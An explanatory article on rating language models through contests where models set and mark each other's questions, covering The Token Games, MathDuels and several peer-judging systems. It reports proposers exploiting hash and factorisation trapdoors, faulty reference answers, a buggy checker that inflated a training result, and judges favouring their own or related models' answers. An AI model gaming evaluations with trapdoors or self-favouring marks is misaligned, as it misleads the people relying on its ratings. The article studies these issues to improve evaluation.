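# Rating AI models on open-ended questions they set for each other, where no answer key exists

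## How models test each other when answers can be checked

In some recent tests of large language models, each model writes hard questions for the others. It earns its rating by solving their questions and by writing questions they cannot solve. A model is called the proposer when it writes a question and a solver when it tries to answer one.

The method works well in code and in mathematics with a single final answer, because a program can check the answer. No program can check a legal argument or a research plan, so a contest over such questions needs another way to decide which model did better. Contests with checkable answers show what the checker contributes, and therefore what an open-ended contest has to replace.

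### Why fixed tests stop separating strong models

Models are usually tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark is useful as long as the models' scores are spread out. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to the highest result achieved on it and the differences between their scores are too small to tell from chance.

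One study of 60 widely used text benchmarks compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap divided by its standard error, so the index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks to zero. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the benchmarks, which means that first and fifth place were no more than about 0.6 standard errors apart.

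The figure of 29 depends a lot on how one sets the margin of error. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which keeps a few enormous tests from dominating but makes more models look tied. When they used the full n instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The order from most to least saturated barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Saturation therefore seems common, but the claim that it affects half of all benchmarks is much less certain.

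Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference in this data, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so that comparison is weak. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice also made no visible difference, and those two groups were similar in size (31 and 28) and age. Larger tests held up better, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers keep refreshing the questions.

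Somebody has to keep writing new, harder questions. Several models now score above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of school and university subjects. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, whose developers reported none, though possibly for reasons other than these high scores. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert-written questions, offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract submissions, according to Henniger and Poesia's *The Token Games* (2026). Even expert questions may not stay hard for long. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models scored nearly 90% within about a year of its release.

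### Contestants who set the problems

An older way of comparing experts is to have them set problems for each other, which doesn't require an examiner who is better than they are. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a mathematical contest. Under the terms described in *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), each man left thirty problems with a notary, and the winner would be whoever had solved more of his opponent's problems after fifty days. Fior had learned a formula for one kind of cubic equation from his teacher and boasted that nobody else could solve such equations. Tartaglia found the method independently and solved all thirty of Fior's problems in a short time, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

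Spectators could check a result like this without understanding how Tartaglia had found it, by substituting the root back into the cubic equation. The contest also had no fixed limit on difficulty, since a stronger mathematician could always bring harder problems. Famous problems were a poor choice because the opponent might already know the answers. Henniger and Poesia, and separately Xu and colleagues, built contests for language models on this pattern.

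### The Token Games

The Token Games is a series of duels, each between two models. Each question is a programming puzzle, a short Python function that takes an input x and returns True or False. A model solves the puzzle by finding any x for which the function returns True.

Puzzles in this format can draw on subjects other than programming. For example, a function can check in one line whether two large whole numbers u and v satisfy u² − 61v² = 1, but finding the numbers takes some number theory, and the code does not reveal them. By Henniger and Poesia's count, 85% of the puzzles in their tournament involved mathematics, cryptography or self-reference, and no software-engineering topic was common.

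A round goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes a function and a sample solution. It can reason in private before it commits to them.
2. A computer runs the function on the sample solution. If the result is anything other than True, or if the code crashes or runs out of time, the solver gets the point and the round ends.
3. If the sample solution works, the solver sees the function, but not the proposer's notes, and submits an input of its own.
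4. The computer runs the function on the solver's input. If it returns True, the round is a draw. If not, the proposer gets the point.

The models then swap roles. A duel lasts fourteen rounds, seven in each role, and the model with more points wins. Both models see the earlier puzzles and their results, so a proposer can set harder puzzles if its opponent keeps solving them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro once posed the equation above with the added requirement that v exceed 10¹⁷. It used the right theory but made a mistake multiplying large numbers, so the pair it submitted did not solve its own problem. GPT-5.5 won the point without having to answer.

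A model scores points only when the opponent fails to solve its puzzle or when the opponent's sample solution is faulty. Solving a puzzle earns no points and only keeps the solver from losing the round. This scoring affects what the final ranking measures.

### From results to ratings

Henniger and Poesia ran 18 models against each other in every ordered pair, three times over, which gave 918 duels. To turn such results into a ranking, most tests of this kind use a rating: a number that places a model relative to the others in the same test. Nearly all of these ratings come from one formula,

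$$P = \sigma(s - d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - d)}}$$

where s is the strength of one side, d is the strength of whatever it faces, and P is the chance that the first side wins. Only the difference between s and d matters. Equal sides each have an even chance. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The formula has three names, depending on what stands on the other side and on the units:

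| Form | Who faces whom | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | model A against model B | σ(s_A − s_B) |
| Rasch | a solver against a question of difficulty d | σ(s − d) |
| Elo | model A against model B, in chess units | 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)) |

Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry strengths multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174. If model A has an Elo rating of 1100 and model B has 1000, A's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%. A gap of 400 points gives about 91%.

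Henniger and Poesia estimate the ratings by searching for the set that makes the observed results most probable, counting a draw as half a win for each side. Adding the same number to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so they fix Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1000. A rating of 1300 therefore has meaning only within the pool of models used to calculate it.

### What the duels found

GPT-5.4 came first with 1746 points and GPT-5.5 second with 1445, a gap that corresponds to an expected win rate of about 85% for GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.5. GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before it answers, came last with 135. The tournament cost about $2,350. Its ranking resembled those of five benchmarks with questions the contestants did not write, with rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.84.

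The three repetitions are in effect three separate tournaments, and their rankings agree at 0.95, so the ratings change little when the test is repeated. Part of this stability comes from the wide range of ability among the models, since luck will not lift GPT-4o above GPT-5.4. Individual pairings were less consistent. The result was the same all three times in 61% of them, and in about 18% each model beat the other at least once. When Henniger and Poesia resampled the results at random many times, the same two models came first and second in the same order in 97% of the samples, but the same three models filled the top three places in only 61%.

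Writing good puzzles was much harder than solving them. Proposers won only 16.3% of their rounds. The opponent solved 55.6% of all puzzles, and in another 28.2% the proposer's own sample solution was wrong. GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of the valid puzzles it faced but won only 38.2% of its rounds as proposer. GPT-5.4 was the only model to win more than half of its rounds as proposer (60.4%). Claude Haiku 4.5 won 1.8%, mostly because its puzzles were too easy.

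The tournament mostly measures the ability to write a hard puzzle and give a correct solution to it. Ranking the models on proposing alone changes the overall ranking by only two swaps between neighbours. The clearest example is probably GPT-5.5 with reduced reasoning effort. It solved 89% of the valid puzzles, the fifth-best result, but two-thirds of its own sample solutions were wrong, and it finished fourteenth.

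This also qualifies Henniger and Poesia's claim that a duel cannot saturate. In principle, a stronger model can always set harder puzzles. But the top two models already solve nearly every valid puzzle that other models set them, so telling the leaders apart depends on whether any model can write puzzles that are both harder and correct. Proposers made some progress within duels, stumping their opponents 117 times in the first round and 174 times in the fourteenth, but faulty sample solutions also rose, from 207 to 254.

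Henniger and Poesia tested whether proposers do well by finding a particular opponent's blind spot. They gave the valid puzzles to three models outside the duels and ranked the proposers by how often these models failed on each one's puzzles. This ranking matched the ranking by success in the duels almost exactly (correlation 0.99). Solvers were also no better at puzzles from their own developer's models.

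### MathDuels

Xu and colleagues use mathematics problems written in ordinary language, each with a single expression as its answer. Nineteen models write 30 problems each across six areas, from analysis to statistics. Every model attempts every problem it did not write, so there are no head-to-head matches.

A proposer writes each problem in three stages. It first writes itself instructions for making a hard problem in the given area, then follows them to produce a problem with an answer, and finally rewrites the problem so that it takes deeper reasoning. Xu and colleagues tried shorter versions of this procedure with the four strongest proposers. Solvers got 5.1% of the problems wrong when proposers wrote them directly, 9.5% when proposers first wrote themselves instructions, and 25.0% with the rewriting stage.

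Software then compares each solver's final expression with the proposer's answer and accepts any mathematically equivalent form. If at least one solver disagrees with the proposer, a verifier model, GPT-5.4, reads the problem, the proposer's answer, and the solvers' answers and reasoning. It drops the problem if there is no unique, well-defined answer. Otherwise it picks the correct answer from the candidates, and that answer replaces the proposer's.

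A program does only part of the checking in MathDuels, and one of the nineteen contestant models does the rest. To see how much this matters, Xu and colleagues repeated the model's step on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier. The two models agreed on whether to drop a problem in 97.5% of cases, and on the right answer for 99.4% of the problems that both kept. They chose different answers on two problems, and a check by hand showed that each model had been wrong once. This is good evidence that the choice of verifier hardly affects the results, but weaker evidence that the verdicts are correct. Two models can make the same mistake, and a problem never reaches the verifier if every solver agrees with the proposer.

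The ratings use the Rasch form, which estimates every solver's strength and every problem's difficulty together from the record of who solved what. The estimated difficulty of a problem that everyone solves would fall without limit, so Xu and colleagues add a small penalty on extreme values. A model's rating as a proposer is the average difficulty of its problems, and its final rating is the average of its solver and proposer ratings.

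The models wrote 570 problems, and the verifier dropped 11. About 39% of the remaining 559 did not distinguish the solvers, because every solver got them right. GPT-5.4 had the highest solver rating (2268, against 2214 for Gemini 3.1 Pro), but Gemini had a much higher proposer rating (1624 against 1473) and came first overall. The two skills can diverge further, as with Grok 4.20, which ranked seventh as a solver and last as a proposer. One of Grok's problems was to find the degree of a certain number field, which follows from a textbook formula, and every solver got it right. One of Gemini's, just as short to state, was to count the groups of order 2024 that have all their elements of odd order inside the commutator subgroup, and only eight models solved it.

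The final ranking is fairly coarse. Xu and colleagues calculated the best and worst place each model could hold given the margins of error, and the average range was about 5 places out of 19. Gemini 3.1 Pro was first or second, while Claude Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from third to eighth. *DataTrace* (2026) tests how well newer models trace faults in data back to their causes, and its self-play rating has the same pattern. The top model and the bottom two stand apart, and the ratings in the middle overlap. Even with a checker, thirty problems per model are enough to identify the strongest and weakest models but not to order the rest.

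### What the checker does

In these contests, a checker determines who is right. It also rejects bad questions and stops a proposer from winning with a false answer.

Without a check on the questions, the easiest way to stump an opponent would be to write a puzzle with no solution. In The Token Games, a computer check rejected 3,621 of 12,852 puzzles because the sample solution failed. In one of them, Grok 4.20 asked for a number that equals zero and has a negative reciprocal. The intended answer was −0.0, which works in some computer number systems, but Python stops with an error on any division by zero, so no input could work. A sample solution that passes proves that the puzzle has at least one answer. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) also establishes that a problem is valid before counting a solver's failure as a sign of difficulty, in its case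 when models write problems for training.

The Token Games accepts any answer that satisfies the puzzle's function, even if the proposer intended a different one. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a puzzle around a cryptographic calculation and intended the answer 233341700023, but GPT-5.5 noticed that 1 also satisfies the function, and the round was a draw. The checker can also reject a correct answer because of its formatting. Claude Opus 4.8 once found the intended answer but lost the round because it put formatting marks around it.

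A subtler danger is that a proposer can set a sound problem but have the wrong answer to it. In MathDuels, DeepSeek V3.2 asked for the norm of a certain operator (roughly, the most by which it can stretch a function) and gave 2/√(5π). The correct value is 1/π, and fifteen of the seventeen models that Xu and colleagues counted found it. If DeepSeek's answer had stood, all fifteen would have been marked wrong, and the Rasch formula would have rated a routine problem as one of the hardest in the pool and given DeepSeek credit for it. The verifier replaced the answer. Xu and colleagues also limit the credit a proposer can get for a problem of its own that it got wrong to the average difficulty of the problems it answered correctly.

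## What is lost when no answer key exists

A question can lack an answer key because nobody knows the answer, the answer is too long to check, or several different answers would be equally good. All three kinds of question are non-verifiable, meaning that no available program can check an answer at the time of the test, but an examiner has more information for judging answers in some cases than in others.

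### Four degrees of checkability

| Degree | What an examiner can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | A program shows whether the answer is right | A Token Games puzzle |
| Unknown | A right answer exists, but no available examiner knows it | An unsolved problem |
| Refutable | Nobody can confirm the whole answer, but people can prove specific errors in it | A 50-page proof |
| Open | No single answer is right, though some are better than others | A condolence letter |

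Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, define the refutable kind exactly. They call a domain witness-admitting if wrong answers have witnesses. A witness proves that an answer is wrong, and a person can verify it by reading only a short excerpt of the answer. Examples are a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test case or a contradiction between two lines. If nobody finds a witness, the answer may still be wrong.

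Marro and colleagues give the example of a 50-page proof. Confirming all of it may be infeasible, but a reader can often tell whether one disputed step follows from the step before. If someone translated the proof into a formal language such as Lean, software could check every step. Marro and colleagues doubt that this solves the general problem, because many tasks are hard to formalise and the formal statement may differ from what people meant to prove. They also argue that if an AI system writes a formal proof too long to read, people have to trust the system they wanted to evaluate. This last argument seems mistaken, because the software tests each step no matter who wrote it. A reader has to understand only the definitions and the theorem, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

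A ten-year forecast can't be checked for ten years, which is too late to rank today's models. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of whether a 70% forecast was good, since such events should fail to happen three times in ten. An examiner would need many forecasts from each model. Some forecasts can be rejected immediately, for example if a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes a 60% chance each.

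A policy memo mixes all four degrees. A program can check whether the budget adds up, and a misreading of a statute is refutable. The effect of a proposed tax on employment is unknown. The choice between lower rents and more green space is open, because reasonable people weigh them differently. So for most real questions, it makes more sense to sort each claim than the whole task.

A condolence letter can contain a provable error, such as the wrong name for the person who died, but a letter with no errors can still be cold or trite. Searching for errors can help a lot in grading proofs, because a proof with no errors is correct, but it can only rule out the worst letters. Marro and colleagues leave open whether their approach extends to creative writing, ethical reasoning or policy analysis.

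### The checker's three jobs

An answer key is mainly used to decide which answers are right. Any substitute will make mistakes, and it is hard to find out how many. *UQ* (2025) collects unsolved questions and screens models' answers with validators, which try to rule out false answers rather than prove true ones. The validators are often wrong, though they can still help human reviewers. Measuring their accuracy requires known answers, so *UQ* tests them on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are similarly difficult and varied. Their accuracy there may not carry over to the unsolved questions, and checking this would require solving some of them.

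A vote can also substitute for an answer key. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) trains models on questions that a model writes. In code, where checking is easier than solving, the proposer supplies test cases. In arithmetic, checking an answer takes about as much reasoning as finding it, so the proposer supplies no solution and the method treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Whether a vote works on a hard question depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Only eight of the eighteen solvers in MathDuels correctly answered Gemini's question about groups of order 2024. A vote would have found the right answer if the other ten had each given a different wrong answer, but not if nine of them had made the same mistake.

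The checker also rejects bad questions. According to *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, when models train on each other's problems without this check, the proposer earns high rewards for invalid problems and training eventually collapses.

Henniger and Poesia's results allow a rough estimate of how much a missing answer key can distort a rating contest. Qwen3-Coder won only 0.6% of its rounds as proposer in The Token Games, mainly because its sample solution failed for 678 of its 714 puzzles. If the computer had tested only the solvers' inputs, and no solver could have solved a puzzle with a faulty sample solution, Qwen3-Coder would have won 96% of its rounds as proposer, GPT-4o 75%, and GPT-5.4, the actual winner, 67%. These figures are upper bounds, since solvers might have found working inputs for some of those puzzles. Still, a contest that didn't check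 sample solutions could plausibly have ranked the two worst proposers above the best one.

The answer key's remaining job is to stop a proposer from winning with a false answer, and even a program can do this badly. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) trains models on a game in which the proposer rewrites a program so that it behaves differently on at least one input. The proposer supplies such an input, and a computer runs both versions on it to confirm the difference. The solver then has to find an input on which the two versions differ.

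An early version of the checking code had a bug that made it accept some inputs on which the two programs did not really differ. A model trained with the faulty checker appeared to improve from 2.8% to 7.4% on a benchmark of code understanding. With a corrected checker, the trained model scored 2.5%. Miceli Barone and colleagues had already submitted the inflated result for review, and they later corrected it. They could do so because they could find the right verdict on each pair of programs by running them again. A contest over policy memos has no equivalent test for its judges' verdicts.

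### Private information and trapdoors

A contest can partly replace the checker by making the proposer commit to an answer before any solver replies. Otherwise, a proposer could ask "What number am I thinking of?" and declare every guess wrong.

A chat assistant hosting a number-guessing game may not have chosen a secret number. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) studies this in Bulls and Cows, where the host scores each guess by how many digits are correct and how many are in the right place. The version it simulates has 27,216 possible secrets. By the middle of a typical game, the earlier replies have ruled out almost every possible reply to a new guess, so a host with no fixed secret has to work out each time which replies are still consistent. The paper proposes that the host commit to a number, score the guesses and then reveal the number.

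Commitment prevents the proposer from changing the number after seeing the guesses, but the guessing game still does not measure ability. If the number is between 1 and 1,000, every solver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it, because only the proposer has any information about it. The rating formula would treat the question as extremely difficult, and thirty such questions would give a model a very high proposer rating in MathDuels if the verifier accepted them.

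Open questions have a milder form of the same fault. If a proposer asks for the best first line of a condolence letter and commits to one as the answer, the solver has to guess the proposer's taste and gets no credit for writing a better line.

The question "Factorise N" contains all the information needed to answer it, since N determines its factors. The proposer picks two prime numbers and multiplies them to get N. If they are 83 and 97, N is 8,051, and a solver can recover them by trying small primes. If they have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover well-chosen primes of that size in a practical time. This is a trapdoor, a problem that is easy for whoever built it and practically impossible for anyone else. Commitment doesn't help here because the committed answer is correct, and anyone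 can confirm it by multiplying.

Even with a perfect checker, a weak model that knew a trapdoor trick could beat a much stronger one. In an example Miceli Barone and colleagues give from their own game, the proposer picks the phrase "correct horse battery staple" and computes its hash, a fixed-length code that is easy to calculate and extremely hard to reverse. It then writes a program that returns "Bananas" for any input with that hash and otherwise behaves like the original. A computer can confirm the difference at once, but a solver trying inputs one by one would need longer than the age of the universe to find it.

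The Token Games included puzzles of this sort. GPT-5.4 won a round with six lines of code that concealed a factorisation problem whose intended factor was 2¹²⁷ − 1. About 48% of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing, and about 51% of GPT-5.5's involved cryptography. These two models finished first and second, so their high rankings may partly reflect skill at building trapdoors.

But most of GPT-5.4's puzzles were probably not pure trapdoors. Henniger and Poesia later gave each model its own valid puzzles without its notes, and GPT-5.4 solved 83% of them, which would have been unlikely if the answers had depended on secrets it no longer had. For about 15% of its valid puzzles, both GPT-5.4 and its opponent failed. Henniger and Poesia attribute such failures to genuine difficulty, but trapdoors would cause them too.

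Arithmetic errors also limited the contestants. DeepSeek V3.2 once set a small code-breaking puzzle and lost the round because its sample solution was wrong. If proposers could run programs, they would rarely make this kind of mistake and could build trapdoors more easily.

One remedy is to stop rewarding questions that nobody can answer. Miceli Barone and colleagues define a question's difficulty as

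$$10\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

where k is the number of the solver's n attempts that succeed. They recommend lowering the proposer's target from 10 to a value such as 7, which means a 30% success rate, if the solver starts to fall behind. Their own proposer never became strong enough to require this, so the remedy is untested in their experiments. *Self-Questioning Language Models* has a similar rule for arithmetic, where the proposer earns nothing if the solver's answers all match or if none do.

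A pure trapdoor has a difficulty of 10 and would miss the lower target. But "Which number from 1 to 3 am I thinking of?" has an expected difficulty of 6.7, so questions that rely on private information can still pass. In a rating contest, the remedy would also give little or no reward for a sound question that only its proposer can answer, even though the contest needs such questions to identify a model far ahead of the others.

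### When people can no longer write, answer or grade the questions

A competent human examiner would throw out the guessing game and would catch many false answers. Marro and colleagues consider what happens once models outgrow their examiners. They call this the post-comprehension regime, in which current methods of benchmarking no longer measure any significant improvement in the best models. At least one of four conditions then holds:

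1. People cannot reliably write questions that test the best models.
2. No ground truth is available. A model may propose a reference answer, but people cannot verify it.
3. People cannot evaluate a whole answer.
4. Difficulty labels stop being meaningful, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

The argument about writing questions is mostly about how much work it takes. A useful question has to be too hard for current models, have a well-defined answer and be feasible for a person to write. Research mathematicians reportedly spent months writing a few hundred research-level problems for FrontierMath. Making a question longer or more complicated takes less work, but Marro and colleagues argue that this often adds ambiguity faster than difficulty.

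Calculators, search engines and AI assistants help verify answers, but people still have to use the tools correctly, interpret their output and trust it. Marro and colleagues expect that work to exceed what people can do as solutions get longer. Difficulty is also hard to judge. A question may look hard because it needs a new idea or because it omits an assumption, and finding out which often means nearly solving it.

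Losing difficulty labels probably matters least, since the formula Xu and colleagues use works without them. But the formula cannot distinguish a hard question from a broken one, so a contest still needs some way to remove broken questions.

These conditions concern the examiners' abilities rather than the kind of task. A condolence letter has no answer key, but most people can tell a kind letter from a careless one, and better models won't change that. A proof is either valid or not, even if nobody can follow it. Human judges may disagree about letters because their tastes differ, and adding more judges gives a better picture of what people prefer, but it doesn't help much with a proof that nobody can follow.

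### What could replace the key

Without an answer key, the most direct option is to let models judge the answers, sometimes the same models that are competing. This works for any kind of question, including a request to write a letter, but the ratings then depend on the judges' accuracy and fairness. Marro and colleagues instead accept an answer if critics fail to prove an error in it. Their method suits questions whose answers can be refuted much better than open ones. A contest can also run without a judge and reward proposers for questions that solvers disagree on. However, it may still score the solvers against a false answer that the proposer committed to.

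## Letting the models mark each other's answers

In a peer evaluation, the rated models answer a set of questions, usually ones they wrote themselves, and then mark one another's answers. A model that marks answers is called a judge, and several judges whose verdicts are combined form a panel.

In most of these contests, unlike The Token Games and MathDuels, a model earns its rating only from its answers and gets no credit for writing a question that stumps the others. This removes the incentive to build trapdoors or commit to false answers, but also the incentive to write hard questions.

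### A committee and a council

Early systems differed in how many models judged the answers. In *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one model, the examiner, writes all the opening questions, in eight categories from role-play to coding. Two contestants then debate each question over three rounds, criticising each other's answers and asking follow-up questions. The judges are the five highest-ranked models at that point, excluding the two contestants and any model from the same families. Each judge reads the debate and votes for one side or a tie. The judges then read each other's verdicts and vote again, and the majority decides.

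Auto-Arena's ranking of nine models had a rank correlation of 0.917 with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The correlation fell to 0.867 without the debates and to 0.883 without the judges' discussion. These drops are small. With nine models, a single swap between neighbours changes the correlation by 0.017, so the first drop equals about three swaps and the second about two. The discussion also raised agreement between pairs of judges from 53% to 64%, but this is weak evidence that the verdicts improved, because the judges had just read one another's opinions.

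*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) ranked 20 models on emotional intelligence. Each model expanded five short human-written scenarios into detailed first-person dilemmas, making 100 in all. Every model then gave advice on every dilemma and judged the advice. Comparing all pairs of answers would have taken each judge 190 comparisons per dilemma, so the judges instead compared each answer with that of one fixed opponent, Qwen-1.5-32B, once in each order. If a judge's preference changed with the order, the result counted as a tie.

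The Council's designers tried three ways of combining the verdicts: taking the majority view on each comparison, averaging the judges' views, and counting every judge's verdict as a separate result. Counting every verdict separately distinguished 90.5% of the pairs of models by more than their margins of error, against 73.7% for majority voting and 53.3% for an average judge working alone. Some of this gain is probably an artefact, because twenty verdicts on the same two answers are not independent evidence.

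The fixed opponent may also have biased the ranking. Qwen-1.5-110B came first, ahead of GPT-4o, although it was only twentieth on Chatbot Arena. The designers suspect that comparing it with a smaller model of its own family helped it. Length also affected the ranking, for which the prompt suggested a limit of 250 words. Gemini 1.0 Pro averaged 228 words and came fourth, while its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 115 and came last.

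### Marking against the proposer's answer

In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), eight models take turns as proposer, setting a question and supplying a reference answer. The other seven models answer without seeing the reference answer. All eight then see it and mark every answer except their own. In mathematics, they rank the answers, and each answer gets points for its place, from six for the best downwards (a Borda count). In programming, they give marks out of 100 using criteria written by the proposer. Five runs per subject produced 1,960 marks in each.

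A reference answer can help a judge that couldn't solve the problem, but comparing an answer with it may take some mathematics of its own. Guo and colleagues present one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's problems as an example of professional-level question writing. It defines a sequence by adding up the digits of n in base 3, with aₙ = 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. It then asks for the value at s = 0 of the function

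$$F(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{a_n}{n^s}$$

after extending F beyond the range where the series converges. Most of the solvers got it wrong.

The problem simplifies because every power of 3 is odd. The digit sum is therefore even exactly when n is even, so aₙ = (−1)ⁿ. This makes F a textbook series, and its value at 0 is −1/2. Gemini's reference answer doesn't use this simplification and gives the value as an infinite sum of logarithms divided by ln 3. The expression is correct, but a judge comparing it with a solver's "−1/2" would have to notice that the two are equal.

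At least three people checked each question and reference answer and found none that were unsolvable or inconsistent. When Guo and colleagues repeated the marking without the reference answers, the rankings stayed largely the same. The judges could apparently assess most of these answers unaided, which is plausible in mathematics and programming. Guo and colleagues warn that reference answers may be less effective for open-ended tasks.

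The rankings were only moderately stable. On Guo and colleagues' measure, the top four models in different runs overlapped by 70.7% on average, compared with 50% for random rankings of eight models. Two runs put the same model first only 43% of the time. The standard deviation of a model's mathematics score across runs was typically between 3 and 11 points out of 100, while o3-mini and o1, which were neighbours in the ranking, were 2.5 points apart.

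Guo and colleagues also found that OpenAI's three models gave one another's programs 79.9 points on average and everyone else's 70.9. They note that this could be favouritism or that OpenAI's programs could be better. A rough calculation from their published averages suggests that the five judges from other developers gave OpenAI's programs about 76.5 points and the rest about 69.5. So about 7 points of the 9-point gap seem to reflect a view that all the judges shared, and favouritism might explain the other 2.

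### Giving high scorers more say

In League of LLMs, every judge's marks count equally. Loi, Muià and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBench*, give more weight to judges whose own answers score well. They tested twelve small open models over 40 rounds, each of which goes as follows:

1. A randomly chosen model writes a question on one of ten topics, from mathematics to creative writing.
2. All the models rate the question from 1 to 5. It goes forward if the weighted mean is at least 3.5 and the weighted median at least 3.
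3. All the models answer it, including the one that wrote it.
4. All the models mark every answer from 1 to 5, including their own.
5. The marks update each model's average score, and the averages set the judges' weights for the next round.

If model j has an average score of $c_j$ so far, its weight as a judge is

$$w_j = \frac{c_j}{\sum_k c_k}$$

Three models with averages of 4.5, 3 and 1.5 would therefore have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. An answer's score is the weighted average of the marks it receives.

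This formula assumes that models which answer well also judge well. The Language Model Council gives some reason to doubt this, because success at the emotional-intelligence task was only weakly correlated with each judging quality the Council's designers measured, such as giving the same verdict when the order of the answers changes. In AutoBench the assumption made little difference, because the final averages were so close that the judges' weights were nearly equal.

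Those averages are suspiciously close together. They ran from 3.58 to 4.17, while the same models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, ran from 8% to 73%. The marking instructions allow at most 2 points for an answer with any factual error, yet SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that scored 12% on MMLU-Pro, averaged 3.80. In mathematics, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 3.79, slightly more than gpt-oss-20b (3.70), which was by far the strongest model in the group. With only about four questions per topic, one odd question could explain that reversal, but chance is a less likely explanation for how close the averages are overall. Either the questions were easy enough for very weak models, or the judges missed a lot of errors.

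### What moves the marks besides the answers

*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) studies how the conditions of judging affect the marks. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 35 questions, for a total of 420. Every model answered all 420, in up to 200 words per answer. A shared search tool supplied information for questions about current events. The models then marked one another's answers from 1 to 10. Each of the 5,040 answers received 11 marks, excluding the model's mark for its own answer, which makes 55,440 judgements in total.

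Margalit and colleagues ran the whole marking stage three times:

| Run | Model names | Order of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Main ranking | Hidden | Random |
| Test of names | Shown | Random |
| Test of order | Hidden | Fixed |

Showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. With a fixed order, the model in the first slot scored 0.39 points higher than it did with a random order, and the largest drop in a later slot was 0.16 points. Each slot always held the same model, so the first model's answers may have benefited more from coming first than other models' answers would. Random ordering takes little effort and removes the problem either way.

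The judges also differed in severity. Models that scored well tended to give lower marks, with a correlation of −0.685 across the twelve. Part of this is probably because models don't mark their own answers, so the best model marks a weaker set of answers than the others do.

A severe judge can also gain a small advantage, because its low marks reduce its rivals' averages but not its own. With eleven judges per answer, a judge that marks one point lower than the others would take about 0.09 points off each rival's average. Margalit and colleagues corrected for severity in two ways, and neither changed the order of the top five. The corrected rankings had correlations of 0.979 and 0.993 with the original.

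The models showed little sign of doing better on their own questions. On average, they scored 0.04 points higher on them, although Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower. Most models did give their own answers higher marks than other models gave those answers, so the ranking leaves out the marks models gave themselves.

Two judges' marks had an average correlation of 0.609. This is moderate agreement, but it doesn't show that the judges were right, because models can share mistaken preferences.

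### What models ask when difficulty earns nothing

One of the researchers behind Agents-as-Peers read all 420 questions and found only 346 distinct tasks. Six models had written the same puzzle, word for word, about five machines that make five widgets in five minutes. Five had asked for the capital of Australia, and seven questions asked in different ways how to change a flat tyre. About 38% of the reasoning questions were redundant, but only 2% of the creative ones were.

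The current-events questions were also less demanding than their name suggests. Only 35 of the 77 had a definite answer that required fresh information. Another 19 concerned events from 2023 or 2024, which the models could have learned about in training, and the remaining 23 had no definite answer.

The repeats don't favour any model, since every model answers every question. But they give extra weight to a few well-known puzzles. They also make the ranking look more certain than it is, because its margins of error treat the 420 questions as 420 separate tests.

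Easy questions are probably a bigger problem for the ranking. The same researcher marked 588 of the answers and gave 90.3% of them at least 7 out of 10. When nearly every answer is good, the differences between models depend on a few failures and on qualities such as polish and completeness.

The instructions may explain much of this. Margalit and colleagues asked for "diverse questions for testing AI capabilities" and did not ask for hard ones. Guo and colleagues told proposers in mathematics to start from one of the most difficult problems they knew, and Gemini's example is harder than naming a capital city. Asking for hard questions works better with some models than with others. In programming, o3-mini had the second-highest score for its answers, but its questions were among the easiest for the other models.

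### Scores, pairs and full rankings

A judge can mark each answer separately, choose between two answers or put all of them in order. The amount of work varies a lot:

| Format | What a judge does | Decisions on 12 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Marks each answer | 12 |
| All pairs | Picks the better of every two answers | 66 |
| Pairs with a fixed opponent | Compares every other answer with one model's answer | 11 |
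| Full ranking | Orders all the answers | 1 long one |

*SCAN* (2025) cites earlier studies in which pairwise choices were usually more reliable than separate scores. Pairwise choices also cancel out a judge's severity, since a harsh judge is equally harsh on both answers. However, *SCAN* rejects pairwise choices because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

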